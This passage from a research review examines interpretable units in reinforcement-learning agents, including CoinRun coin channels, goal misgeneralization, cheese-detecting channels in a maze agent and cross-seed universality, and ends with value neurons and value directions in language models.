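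Hilton and colleagues mention two flaws in the scoring. The researchers could partly guess the number of levels, because an agent that has memorised its levels has a smoother value estimate. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The scoring rule also makes it hard to apply the result to concept neurons. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the features focused on background objects that have no effect on the game, and the researchers scored such features lower. But a channel that reliably detects one background object is a concept neuron in the sense used here, and might have a high Jaccard similarity. The experiment therefore shows that features with sensible roles become more common with more training levels, but not whether selective units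 do.

Comparing agents trained on different numbers of levels also can't separate the effects of diversity and generalisation, because adding levels increases both. One way to separate them would be to train agents on the same 1,000 levels, with and without a technique that improves performance on unseen levels, and then score both groups.

If the hypothesis also holds at other levels of abstraction, more varied artwork should make the early layers easier to interpret, since CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns. Hilton and colleagues tried randomly generated artwork, but this was a poor test because they judged its effect only by synthesised images, which never worked beyond the first layer. They suspect that diversity matters relative to what the task demands.

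### Grouping screens by meaning in other Procgen games

In a later study of Procgen agents, *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) examined a different question, whether a network's hidden layers group similar situations together. They added a module to a PPO agent that compresses the hidden activities for each screen to two numbers and assigns the screen to the nearest of eight cluster centres. The policy then receives the cluster's number as an extra input.

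An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), describes the clusters in several games. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster contains high jumps with the ledge below still in view, and another contains high jumps after the ledge has disappeared. Fifteen people watched clips from Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot, with ten rating each game. They mostly agreed that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill and matched its description, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. It's hard to know how impressive these ratings are, because neighbouring frames usually show the same action anyway and the raters saw no clips grouped by an untrained network for comparison.

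Zhang and colleagues did compare trained and untrained networks in other ways. In FruitBot, the trained agent switched clusters on 11% of steps and the untrained one on 28%. In Jumper, the rates were 22% and 58%, but in Ninja both were about 27%. In all three games, screens in the same cluster also looked less alike after training, so the trained network wasn't just grouping screens by appearance.

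It is unclear how much of this would happen in an ordinary agent, because the module's training pulls screens in the same cluster closer together, and a t-SNE map of a standard PPO agent in CoinRun showed no clear clusters. Like the DQN maps of Zahavy and colleagues, the clusters also depend on the activities of many units together, so they can't show whether any single unit represents a ledge or a jump.

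One small test is more useful for judging whether a cluster's name is accurate. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using an on-screen radar that shows the carrot's direction and distance. Zhang and colleagues described one cluster of screens as showing the agent touching a carrot below it. When they erased the carrot from one of these screens but left the radar, the screen stayed in the cluster. The cluster therefore seems to depend on the radar, although they edited only one screen. CoinRun has a similar ambiguity between the coin and the wall beside it, which researchers have tested by looking at the agent's behaviour.

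### Agents that run past the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that simply runs right earn the same reward. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

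An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the result needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin may have had a small effect on their behavior.

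Agents missed the coin far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a grid game where the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected shields no more than an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone. Both kinds of agent might have a unit that detects shields, since they differ in what they do about shields.

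In these experiments, Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent's value output responds to the end of the level and not noticeably to the coin. Attribution maps highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin. To see whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although in a typical episode the value estimate peaked just before it.

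Although the policy and value outputs of this agent share a convolutional trunk, the value output learned to give higher estimates at the wall, while the policy kept moving the agent right. A unit that raises the value estimate may therefore detect something the agent does not try to reach.

It can also be unclear from the training levels alone what a unit detects. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. If a unit in this agent had been active for the goal, the labels "line detector" and "yellow detector" would have fitted the training mazes equally well.

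The coin channel that Hilton and colleagues found is in a different network, trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. They did not test that network with moved coins. The channel shows that the network detects coins, but not whether the agent would go out of its way for one.

### Cheese detectors in an agent that often misses the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of evidence in a study of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the agent's goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. Mini and colleagues then tested the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was outside that corner and the agent had to choose between the two at some point. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes and headed for the corner in many of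 the others.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels have activity that follows the cheese around the maze. Researchers identified these channels by eye. In training the cheese was always in the corner, so the channels' response carried over to new positions, and it did so better than the agent's behaviour. A convolutional layer makes it easy for a channel's response to carry over, because it applies the same weights at every position.

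To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activities of all 11 with those from another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore also carry a little information about things other than the cheese's location. Swapping activities is a better test than setting them to zero because the network itself produces every substituted value.

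They could also steer the agent by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting an activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This didn't always work, just as real cheese doesn't always attract the agent. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about where the cheese is.

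Another experiment suggests that the layer encodes where the cheese is rather than how strongly it attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's activities changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it weren't there. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, as we might expect it to if the layer encoded the strength of the attraction. The agent's choice also depends on other things, such as how far away the cheese is.

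All of these tests measured actions, so they don't show how the cheese channels affect the value estimate.

These agents could also provide a good test of the diversity hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region that ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. If the hypothesis is right, cheese channels should be rare in the agent whose cheese was always in the corner, since it could learn the route there without detecting cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of all 15 agents but looked for channels mainly in the 5-by-5 agent.

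### Other games, algorithms and sizes

Researchers have reported nameable units in networks that play backgammon, Atari games, CoinRun, mazes, LunarLander, Blackjack and chess. The networks learned by temporal-difference self-play, several versions of DQN, actor-critic methods and AlphaZero's training, so such units aren't limited to one game or one way of learning values. Sokoban may also belong on the list. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the 32 channels of one layer and found features for targets, boxes already on a target and boxes still to be moved, though these features are directions in the layer rather than single units. Some were active one square away from the object, so a square-by-square Jaccard similarity could score a perfectly reliable feature near zero.

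It is much harder to say where such units are common or rare. The studies used different methods and cut-offs for "active", and most describe a few chosen units. Nobody has yet applied one measure of selectivity to the same game across several algorithms. The Atari Zoo team came closest when it looked for a submarine channel in evolved agents and did not find one, but those agents hardly moved their submarines.

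Network size and preprocessing also complicate comparisons. In LunarLander, units in wider networks matched formulas less closely, though this may partly reflect how often the units were active. In Norton's Pong agents with frozen random layers, subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units from a handful to about 60. Two studies of the same game could therefore disagree about the units because they preprocessed the screen differently. Meyes and colleagues describe the universality of their own ablation results as "strongly limited", because they come from one type of agent on three tasks. Most of the studies here have similar limits.

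### Does the same unit come back in a second run?

The race unit, the submarine channel, the buzzsaw channel, the two-legs-down unit and unit 54 each come from a single trained network. If researchers retrained these networks from different random weights, the same unit might reappear under another number, or the network might spread the information over many units. We don't know which would happen, because none of the studies reports checking.

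There is some indirect evidence that the findings hold when a network is retrained. Linear probes gave very similar results on a second AlphaZero run, but they read whole layers rather than individual neurons. The two CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels had average interpretability scores of 81% and 87%, so interpretable features appeared in both runs. Hilton and colleagues do not report whether the two agents' features detected the same objects.

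Work on language models shows how to check whether findings about neurons hold in other networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examines whether individual neurons in models trained from different random seeds activate for the same inputs. It starts with seeds because a new seed is probably the smallest change one can make, so the result indicates how much similarity to expect after larger changes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early studies found few direct matches between neurons, while later work found some neurons that respond to the same things in independently trained models.

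For a game, one could show both networks the same frames and find, for each unit in one, the unit in the other whose activity correlates with it best. These correlations need to be compared with a chance level, because the best of many matches can be high by chance. If the second network has 512 units and the frames amount to 100 independent moments, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.3 even if no units are related. The objects in the frames should also vary independently of the value estimate, since two units that only track that estimate would match each other very well.

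In reinforcement learning, how closely the representations of agents from different seeds agree can depend on the policies they learn, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. Language models trained on a fixed set of texts don't have this difficulty. Suppose one Seaquest agent learns to surface for air and another always suffocates. Low oxygen is a reason for the first agent to go up, but for the second it only predicts the end of the game. If only one of them has an oxygen unit, the cause may be how they play rather than chance in how the network arranges its units. Comparing agents with similar habits and scores would reduce this problem.

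The check would take little work in Atari games, because the Atari Zoo already holds repeated runs with their recorded activities. Researchers could start by looking for the submarine channel in the other Ape-X runs.

### Comparison with human brain activity

If a network's features reflect what a game requires, they might resemble the features people use when they play it. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders. They fed the screens each person had seen to a DQN trained separately on the same game, and used the activity of its hidden units to predict the brain scans.

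The predictions worked in regions that link vision to action, including the posterior parietal cortex. In five of the six people, they were more accurate than predictions from the pixels, from a DQN trained on a different game, or from a network trained only to compress the screens. The last two comparisons suggest that the match doesn't come from visual processing alone.

Cross and colleagues also tested each of the 64 channels in the last convolutional layer separately. In Pong, the channels that best predicted brain activity were those with the most information about the ball and paddles. In Enduro, one of the most predictive channels for every participant seemed to detect cars and the sides of the road. For five of the six participants, one of the least predictive channels detected the score display, which changes when the agent earns a reward but doesn't help it steer. So a DQN can have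 a channel that detects something recognizable but irrelevant to playing well.

The results agree across participants, but each game's results come from one DQN, so this agreement doesn't show whether they would hold for other networks. A brain scan also averages over many nerve cells, so it can't show whether people have anything like a car neuron.

### Value neurons in language models

In recent work on language models, "value neuron" means something different from a concept neuron in a game. These models usually have no value output, so researchers define the value themselves, typically as the chance that the model will end up with a correct answer, and train a probe to predict it. A "neuron" in this work is one number in the list that passes from layer to layer. Researchers claim that it tracks expected success, whereas a submarine or buzzsaw unit is supposed to track an object. The closest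 parallel in games is Norton's description of unit 54 as a value encoder.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* makes the strongest claim about single neurons. Its probe predicts whether a model will solve a problem about as well from fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons as from all of them. In the ablation mentioned earlier, removing the top 1% from one layer cut accuracy on the maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions barely changed, which the paper presents as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

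Another explanation is that solving a maths problem takes many steps, so slight damage can build up, while a factual answer may need only a few words. The paper warns that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activities, and that a probe trained on different samples might select others.

The value neurons of two models overlapped more than expected by chance, but both models came from the same base model and probably inherited their value neurons from it. Finding overlap between them is a much easier test than finding it between two networks trained from scratch.

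Other studies look for directions in a network's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) described features in Llama 3 70B that resemble Q-values and temporal-difference errors when the model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-8B from conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule. They took the model's average activity just after the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average just before. Pushing activity towards the high end of this direction made the model less likely to backtrack on maths problems, and pushing it towards the low end made the model more likely to backtrack.

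They also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The preferred word then scored highest on the value direction in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. A value direction could therefore also be mistaken for one that represents an object. Someone who examined such a copy without knowing how it was trained might find a direction that responds to "grapefruit" and name it after the fruit, although it had tracked expected success all along.

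A language model can also contain information about value without using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles, and trained probes to predict the best move from the models' hidden layers. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move while the probe missed it.

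Part of this result may come from the probes themselves, because they were trained on correct answers that the models never received. But the probes also did well where the shortest route required a detour, so they were not just picking the move that pointed towards the goal. Changing the hidden activity along the probe's direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues got more reliable effects, mainly in later layers, by learning how the activity naturally differs between better and worse actions and adding that difference instead. The direction that best predicts value may therefore not be the one that changes the model's choice.
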